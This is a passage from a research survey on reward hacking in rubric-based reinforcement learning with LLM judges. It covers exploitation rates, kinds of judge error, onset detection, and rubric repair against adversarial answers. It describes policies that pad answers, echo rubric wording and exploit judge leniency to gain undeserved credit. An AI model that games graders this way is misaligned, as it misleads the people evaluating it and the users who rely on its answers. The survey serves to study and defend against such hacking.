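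Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The weak judge is a realistic choice because it costs much less to run and because Gunjal and colleagues trained with it. Each judge supplied the reward for one medical run, with about 12,500 training prompts, and one science run, with about 19,800. All four runs used the same training settings.

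### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can reflect better answers, more judge errors, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject every 25 training steps. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepts now but did not accept at the previous checkpoint. A new credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members reject it, and the exploitation rate is the incorrect share by weight:

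exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the policy's reply about a parent's chest pain changes between steps 100 and 125, with these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges calling an ambulance | 5 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
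| Names the warning signs | 3 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Tells the parent to sit and rest | 2 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Asks about allergies | 2 | yes | no | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the first, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. A majority rule would also count the third and give 70%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. The credit for plain language is also wrong, but the measure excludes it because it isn't new.

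The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of the policy's newly gained credit that was for criteria no panel member thought it had met. With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

The share of new credits given in error could rise partly because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make as training goes on, even if the number of errors stays the same. The scores are therefore useful as further evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the policy improved but stopped improving long before its reward did. The training judge's score rose until the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

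The rise and fall on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded in this experiment, fits this pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give 19%. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration had only one training run, so we don't know how much the rates would vary by chance.

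### Three kinds of judge error

To find out why the training judges accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each criterion and both sides' explanations. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing the logical structure of the error, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then used these sentences to sort all 53,447 cases into three kinds of error. The examples below apply the definitions to the reply about chest pain.

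| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Urges calling an ambulance and unlocking the front door" | Only the advice to call an ambulance |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why delay is dangerous" | "Call now", without a reason |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "States that the pain can spread to the jaw" | "Heart attacks have many symptoms" |

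The judge's most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, is accepting a criterion with two requirements when the answer meets only one. The grading prompt already includes an explicit instruction to accept such a criterion only if the answer meets every part, so a clearer instruction may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into single yes-or-no statements, like the atomic rubrics that Chen and colleagues describe, would prevent this error, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that.

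The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both. These proportions also barely changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of one model. But the categories are broad enough to cover many mistakes that any lenient reader makes, so similar proportions are weak evidence of a common cause.

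The errors show how ordinary this kind of hacking can be. The policy can get undeserved credit by mentioning the right topics without making the specific statements the rubric requires, even if it finds no strange phrase or hidden weakness in the judge to exploit.

### Finding a stopping point without a panel

Running the panel is expensive because three frontier models must grade every answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They calculate it at each checkpoint as follows:

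1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. They measure how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token.
3. They measure the same answer's log-probability when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. They subtract the first figure from the second and average the result over all the answers.

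gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

If an answer averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This is a useful target because the policy is already good at meeting criteria it can read. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the medical rubric was in the model's instructions, about twice the best score the weak-judge run reached without the rubric. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout that run, so if the gap shrank, it was not because the answers written with the rubric got worse.

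In the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training judge's score did not help locate the panel's peak, because it peaked at or near the end of training.

Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point reduced panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score. The signal therefore worked well, although ignoring it would not have reduced the reward much in these runs.

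Mahmoud and colleagues also considered whether longer answers could explain the result, since stock phrases might raise the average probability per token. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. If length explained the result, the gap should have kept closing under the weak judge, where answers grew most, but it stalled. Researchers can use the gap to help decide when to stop training, but not to identify which verdicts are wrong.

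### Dating the start of hacking

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one of them. The CHERRL environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric, and the other looks only for the irrelevant feature that earns the bonus:

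training reward = clean judge's score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers record the clean score separately, so they can see whether the policy is improving or only collecting the bonus.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step that meets two conditions. The training reward must exceed the clean score by a set average margin, and a set share of the highest-scoring answers must contain the feature. The researchers tried twelve combinations of margin and share and took the most common date. These are the six settings in which hacking appeared:

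| Training data | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Favoured words, such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words, such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |

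The researchers define a bias's discoverability as how quickly a policy finds it, and they explain it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. An answer is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 0.58.

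A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers. Training against those answers initially makes the feature less common, which delays its discovery. A ratio near or above 1 means the feature often appears in good answers, so training reinforces it along with everything else in them.

Within each dataset, features with a higher ratio have an earlier onset, but there are only three points per dataset. The pattern doesn't hold across the two datasets, since the feature with the highest ratio is only third to appear. For favoured words on HealthBench, a larger bonus also brought an earlier onset, at step 133 with α = 0.3, step 91 with α = 0.5, and step 70 with α = 1.

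The two settings without hacking were warm closings in instruction-following data and a rigid format in medical answers. The researchers suspect that hacking did not occur there because these features were too rare. The odds ratio does not measure rarity, since a feature can be equally common in good and bad answers but rare in both. Predicting which bias a policy will exploit therefore requires both the odds ratio and the feature's frequency.

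Exploitability is how quickly the policy increases its use of a bias after finding it. In every setting except the three-part format, one of six, use of the feature increased by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B, the policy, to produce each feature, it succeeded in 95–100% of trials for the other three features but in only 66% for the format. Raising the bonus made little difference, as the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers at every value of α. This suggests that a policy is slow to exploit a bias when the required feature is hard to produce, although the evidence comes from only one feature.

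A bias that appears late can still do the most damage. Self-praise was the last of the three biases to appear on HealthBench, and it left the policy with a score of 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training with the clean judge. The bonuses for favoured words and warm closings left the policy at 44.4 and 43.2, both slightly above its starting score.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the step when hacking began. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, picks a feature that may be linked to hacking, and counts how often that feature appears at different steps to narrow down the onset. The best version found hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps, for about five cents of model use per run. Two simpler monitors, which examined 16 checkpoints in isolation,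 missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

This comparison does not measure the agent's false alarm rate, because every run in it contained hacking. Each run also had one strong, deliberately added bias, which is easier to recognise than a mixture of weak ones.

The clean judge is also a model and makes errors. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but the average does not show whether the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. If they do, an error of 0.095 could be enough to change rankings within a group.

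### Can stronger judges fix the problem?

The most direct response to these results is to use a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B removed most of the incorrect credits and stopped the exploitation rate from rising.

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can also help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained under reasoning and non-reasoning judges with 1.7 billion parameters. Both kinds of policy eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, declined. Scores for policies trained under non-reasoning judges dropped very low, while scores for those trained under reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less.

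That reference judge is the same model whose credits Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected 15–28% of the time. A judge is therefore "strong" only relative to the model that checks its work, and a judge that looks reliable in one experiment can be exploitable in another.

Another option is to combine several verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research reports and coding tasks and found that even advanced models made substantial errors. Majority voting consistently improved reliability, but each additional vote helped less. Checking several criteria in one call saved work but lowered accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an ensemble's combined verdict as the training reward. An ensemble can cancel errors that differ between judges, but it will still reward any mistake they share. A developer who trains on an ensemble's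 verdicts also needs some other reference to evaluate the result.

For some tasks, a small judge may be good enough. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), judges decided whether an image caption supported, contradicted or omitted each rubric item. Qwen3-8B reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 with human labels, close to the 0.94 between the human annotators. However, the test covered only 347 judgements, and the items ask about concrete details, which are easier to match than a medical explanation.

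Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts is a poor substitute for comparing them with people's. *Rubricon* (2026), a separate project from Rubicon, ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same criteria and found that its verdicts agreed 97.2% of the time. A judge that always accepts a response meeting only half of a compound criterion would be perfectly repeatable, and the policy could exploit that consistent error.

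### Checking extracted values with code

Yu and colleagues limit the judge's discretion rather than relying on its strength. Their method grades answers to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number, a label or a time, a language model extracts that value from the answer and code compares it with the correct one. Otherwise, a judge model gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Code could do the comparison for about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the model that does this work.

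The method also withholds the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that could see it might work out the solution and credit the answer with something the answer doesn't contain.

In one example, the question is which component in a power plant diagram uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is "boiler". The response describes the process at length and refers to the "main heat exchange vessel" but never uses the word "boiler". A judge model gave it full credit because the description fits a boiler, mistakenly treating implied content as stated. The extractor found no component name, so the code gave the response zero.

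Yu and colleagues tested these safeguards on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. Some faulty responses discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and others used tricks that the researchers had found by searching for weaknesses. The table shows how often the model gave undeserved credit to each kind of faulty response, along with its accuracy on ordinary ones:

| Setting | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
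|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No code check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is nearly the same in every row and is highest without the code check. A developer who tested only on ordinary responses would see no reason to add the safeguards, even though they reduce errors that a policy could learn to exploit. But the reductions are modest, and the full system still gives undeserved credit in 18% of adversarial cases.

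The model in this test was trained for the task, which raised the share of criteria it applied correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. Frontier models supplied the labels for both the training and the accuracy tests, so the 95.0% measures agreement with those models.

Yu and colleagues also compared policies trained with their full method to policies trained on ordinary verifiable rewards. Their method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The methods differ in their rubrics, aggregation rules and checks, so this gain can't be attributed to more accurate judging. The researchers did not train a policy with one safeguard removed.

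Code also can't help with criteria that have no value to extract. It could check whether a condolence note is under 120 words, but a model or a person still has to decide whether the note acknowledges the death warmly enough.

### What a panel of models cannot show

Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusions depend on the panel being right when it disagrees with the training judge. They tested this by comparing the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1. This measure averages the accuracy scores for passed and failed criteria so that neither group dominates, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

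| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's scores are in the range that other studies report for agreement between human experts, so much higher scores may not be possible. GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse than the panel, which supports the finding that the policy exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

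The result for the strong judge is harder to interpret, because GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts about as well as the panel does. This comparison therefore gives no reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the judge. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected could be correct if the panel read those answers too strictly. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as a lower bound on the hacking that people would find. The rates are a lower bound relative to the panel, but the true figure could be higher or lower because the panel sometimes disagrees with experts.

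Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. This does not show that they applied the criteria correctly, because models can also agree when they share a bias. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

The expert comparison also used ordinary answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and different rubrics from those used in training. It didn't include answers from policies that had learned to exploit a judge, which are the most likely to mislead a panel as well. Experts would need to grade answers from early and late in the same training run to show whether the panel stays reliable as the policy changes.

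Even perfect verdicts would cover only the criteria in the rubric. Suppose a reply about chest pain meets every criterion but also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If no criterion mentions false or harmful advice, the training judge, the panel and the experts would all be correct to give the reply full marks.

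## Does the rubric say everything that matters?

To test how much a rubric's omissions matter, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, once with each prompt's rubric and once without it. One model was the policy trained on medical prompts under the strong judge, and the other was the untrained model.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a majority winner (70.4%), the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

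In the comparison without the rubric, the panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7. They saw every pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first answer.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
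| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Every judge on the panel lowered its overall rating, by 0.74 to 1.39 points, so the drop doesn't come from one unusual judge.

In the four main runs, using a stronger judge during training reduced the drop in overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the judges comparing them had no rubric.

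### Do the judges just prefer short answers?

The panel without the rubric still had instructions that defined the five qualities in the table, including conciseness, and told it to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions put the policy at a disadvantage because its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. Much of the fall in the overall rating could be due to longer answers.

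Length also affects the rating for factual correctness, because the instructions base that rating on the number of errors. One or two minor errors give a 5, and three or four errors give a 3. If a tenth of the claims in each of two answers are wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three and gets a 3.

Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training, and the counts fit this reading. They compared each prompt only with itself over time to keep hard prompts from distorting the result. When the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors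 mainly because it made more claims.

More errors still matter to a patient, who might act on any one of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that judge models often prefer longer responses. The preference for the untrained model is therefore not a standard judge bias, but its size depends on how much weight the instructions give to brevity.

The disagreement is harder to settle on HealthBench. The trained policy's score on the physicians' criteria rose by almost half, yet the panel without those criteria preferred the untrained model on 57% of the HealthBench prompts where both comparisons had a winner. The trained policy's average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Physicians might side with the criteria if they want every warning included, or with the panel if they worry about false statements. The study used no human readers to compare whole answers.

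### Rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to the balance of the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one requires the judge to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which penalise faults, carried 8.6%. The split is less lopsided in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

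The table shows how often the policy met each type of criterion before and after training. The last two rows are the absence-based types.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Uses a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
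| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, a requirement that a policy can meet by ending every answer with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. It got worse at leaving out unnecessary material.

It is easier to list what a reply should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. For the question about a parent's chest pain, a doctor could quickly write down that a good reply says to call an ambulance, keep the parent at rest and watch for certain signs. The list of possible faults is open-ended. A reply might give the wrong dose of any drug, invent a statistic, offer false reassurance or spend three paragraphs on diet. A reference answer makes it easier to list what a reply should contain, but it includes none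 of the mistakes a policy might make.

Specific fault criteria also have little effect under GRPO until the policy starts making the mistake. Nearly every reply about chest pain would meet "does not recommend insulin", so in most groups the item would add the same amount to every reward and not affect the comparison between replies. A general item such as "contains no incorrect medical statements" covers every error, but the judge must check every claim from its own knowledge. If the verdict is yes or no, the first error also loses all the credit for the item, and further errors don't lower it any more. The untrained policy met such items only 36.2% of the time, so in most cases another false claim would not have lowered its score on the item.

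Under these rubrics, an extra paragraph can earn credit for several pieces of content and risks little. Consistent with this, meeting presence-based criteria correlated with answer length (0.53), while meeting absence-based criteria did not. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

They also point out that the decline was milder on HealthBench, where the criteria are more balanced. But that balance can't explain the milder ratings, because the same policy, trained on the same lopsided rubrics, wrote the HealthBench answers, and the panel rated them without seeing the HealthBench criteria. A simpler explanation is that answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7.

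### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A controlled test of the explanation came in October 2026. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compare the usual rubric score to recall, the share of wanted items that a search finds. They add a measure of precision, the share of the answer that is worth including, and call the combined reward FORK. It works as follows:

1. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
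2. A grader matches each unit to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the matching units share equally, so four sentences that all urge calling an ambulance get a quarter of a point each.
3. The grader sets a threshold, and units with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with recall R, the normalised weighted sum.

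When both count equally, the reward is:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose two replies about chest pain each earn 80% of the rubric's weight. One has 20 sentences and the other has 10, and each has 8 that are necessary and correct. The usual reward is 0.8 for both. With FORK, the long reply has a precision of 0.4 and its reward falls to 0.53, while the short one has a precision of 0.8 and its reward stays at 0.8.

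Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues, on medical prompts from the same collection. The model won 10.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when trained with the usual reward, and 68.0% when trained with FORK. On HealthBench prompts, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. The FORK-trained model covered about as much of the rubric in much shorter answers, so a policy can learn the desired content without the decline in preference. This is the best evidence that the missing penalty contributed to that decline.

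GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons with the same instructions about brevity that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so part of the improvement could again reflect a preference for short answers. Ryu and colleagues report that judges with other instructions still preferred the FORK model to the untrained one.

FORK also makes gaps in the rubric more harmful, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric has no item about driving, the advice "don't let him drive himself to hospital" lowers the reply's precision, although it could save a life. Under the usual reward, that advice would add nothing to the score.

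### Meeting the wording but not the meaning

A rubric can also mention the right quality in words that a poor answer satisfies. Shan and Shao call the exploitation of such gaps linguistic reward hacking and distinguish three types:

- **Verbosity exploitation:** the policy pads its answer to meet a criterion about completeness. A reply about chest pain might cover "the possible causes" with a page on muscle strain and indigestion.
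- **Criterion bleeding:** the policy meets one criterion at the expense of another. It might avoid harmful advice by refusing to discuss the symptoms at all.
- **Surface pattern matching:** the policy repeats the language of the rubric without doing what it describes, for example by writing "I have ensured safety".

Shan and Shao attribute all three to ambiguous or underspecified criteria, which usually name a quality without describing how to judge it. They present this account as a synthesis of the literature rather than an established finding. Their main case of verbosity exploitation is the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence. Their case study of surface pattern matching uses the judge errors from the same paper. The wording of a criterion is at fault only when a careful reader would also have to give credit, and in these errors the judge often ignored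 a clear requirement.

In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The reply says that guidelines differ between regions, but it gives no schedule and never asks where the patient lives. A careful judge might accept it under the criterion "considers the patient's location", which it arguably meets, but it clearly fails "asks for the patient's location".

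The MetaRubric team tested how often credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion in question, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the team deleted the generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore made surprisingly little difference. The test doesn't show how much of this came from loosely worded criteria and how much from careless judging, which would need different remedies.

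### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

One way to improve a rubric before training is to study strong answers it doesn't distinguish between. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify this approach in *Chasing the Tail* with a theoretical argument about which scoring errors do the most harm.

They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β on KL divergence. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose true quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting model's answers, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The proxy uses the same scale but puts some answers in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then:

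average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

Here q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the proxy scores at u. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. If β is 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

If the proxy reverses the order of the best 40% of answers, the top score goes to answers with a true quality of 0.6, and stronger optimisation moves the policy closer to them. If it reverses the worst 40% instead, the policy still moves toward the best answers, because it rarely writes the misranked ones.

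This model assumes that equally good answers get equal proxy scores. Padding violates that assumption because it can raise an answer's score without improving the answer. The argument shows why a rubric must rank the best answers correctly, but it doesn't describe the kind of hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. They collect answers from stronger models and score them with the rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or sharpens criteria to capture the difference. If both answers about chest pain urge calling an ambulance but only one explains what to tell the dispatcher, that explanation could become a new criterion. They then repeat the process with the revised rubric.

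They used each version of the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The middle columns show how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family, as judged by GPT-4.1. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and "great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, in the last row, from a wider set of strong models.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts | Medical prompts | Finance prompts | HealthBench score |
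|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Great answers helped more than good ones, and a varied set helped most. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, the win rates measure how well the refined criteria captured that model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to rule out a mismatch between rubric writer and judge. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and its score also rose.

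Comparing excellent answers reveals desirable content that the first rubric missed. It is less likely to reveal faults, because excellent answers contain few of them.

### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for faults in a rubric by having a language model write bad answers that would earn full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, then revises the rubric to catch these answers.

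A rubric can omit a criterion or leave one underspecified. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, because no criterion covers the false claim. If a rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what the definition must contain, a wrong definition passes.

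One round of the method has five steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its defect.
2. The verifier, which plays the part of the training judge, grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
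5. The verifier grades the answer again, and a reviewer checks the new wording. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and the other valid criteria remain intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. It mostly refines existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items.

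To measure rubric quality, Yang and colleagues tested how often each rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score, averaged over nine sets of comparisons. Rubrics written directly from the prompt were right 70.1% of the time, rubrics from Zhang and colleagues' method 74.0%, and repaired rubrics 77.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

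The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards. Training with them raised the average scores of three policies on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, by 2.0, 3.3 and 2.7 points, compared with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 for the unrepaired rubrics. None of the training prompts came from HealthBench, and the paper presents the result as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

Repair did not remove the incentive to write long answers in every case. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on AlpacaEval before and after a statistical correction for length:

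| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly from the prompt | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Refined on strong answers | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| Repaired against attacks | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The repaired rubrics gave the best score after correction for length, but the correction reduced their gain from 11.9 points to 4.7. With a smaller policy of 3 billion parameters, the gain was about 8.7 points with or without the correction, so the effect of length varied between models.

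A repair also depends on the quality judge detecting the defect. In the main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the defects and made the repairs. If that model classifies a false medical claim as true, it can't identify the claim as a fault in any of these roles.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how much such a check can affect the result. The benchmark has 169 impossible tasks, each with a packet of evidence and a certificate that lists which claims an answer may and may not make. In a selected set of 45 tasks, attacks succeeded against even the best generator's rubrics in 36% of cases. They never succeeded against rubrics that followed the certificates, so criteria can block these attacks when their writer already knows which claims to forbid. But for one generator, the measured rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending only on how the model that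 checked for exploitation was configured, with the same rubrics, attacking answers and judge's scores each time.

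## Can easy criteria make up for a missed important one?

Under a weighted sum, an answer that fails the most important criterion can regain the lost reward by meeting easy ones. Because of this effect, known as compensation, even a complete rubric with correct verdicts can reward the wrong answer.

One rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives little weight to the decisive point. A patient asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident earns 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs loses 4.3% of the full reward. The other two statements add 6.4%, although one of them only repeats what the patient said.

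Examiners face the same choice. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* distinguishes compensatory scoring, which uses one combined total, from conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in every component. Healthcare educators often believe that students should pass every paper, but compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable. Some exams mix the two. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on fitting contraceptive devices in which trainees had to perform every critical step correctly but only 80% of the others. Rubicon's veto applies the same principle to a reward.

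### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

To measure the effect of compensation, the researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a weighted sum. The medical prompts and rubrics came from a collection called RubricHub. They then scored the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts in two ways:

- **Rubric coverage** is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the rubrics used in training.
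- **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers held out from training. These ask whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

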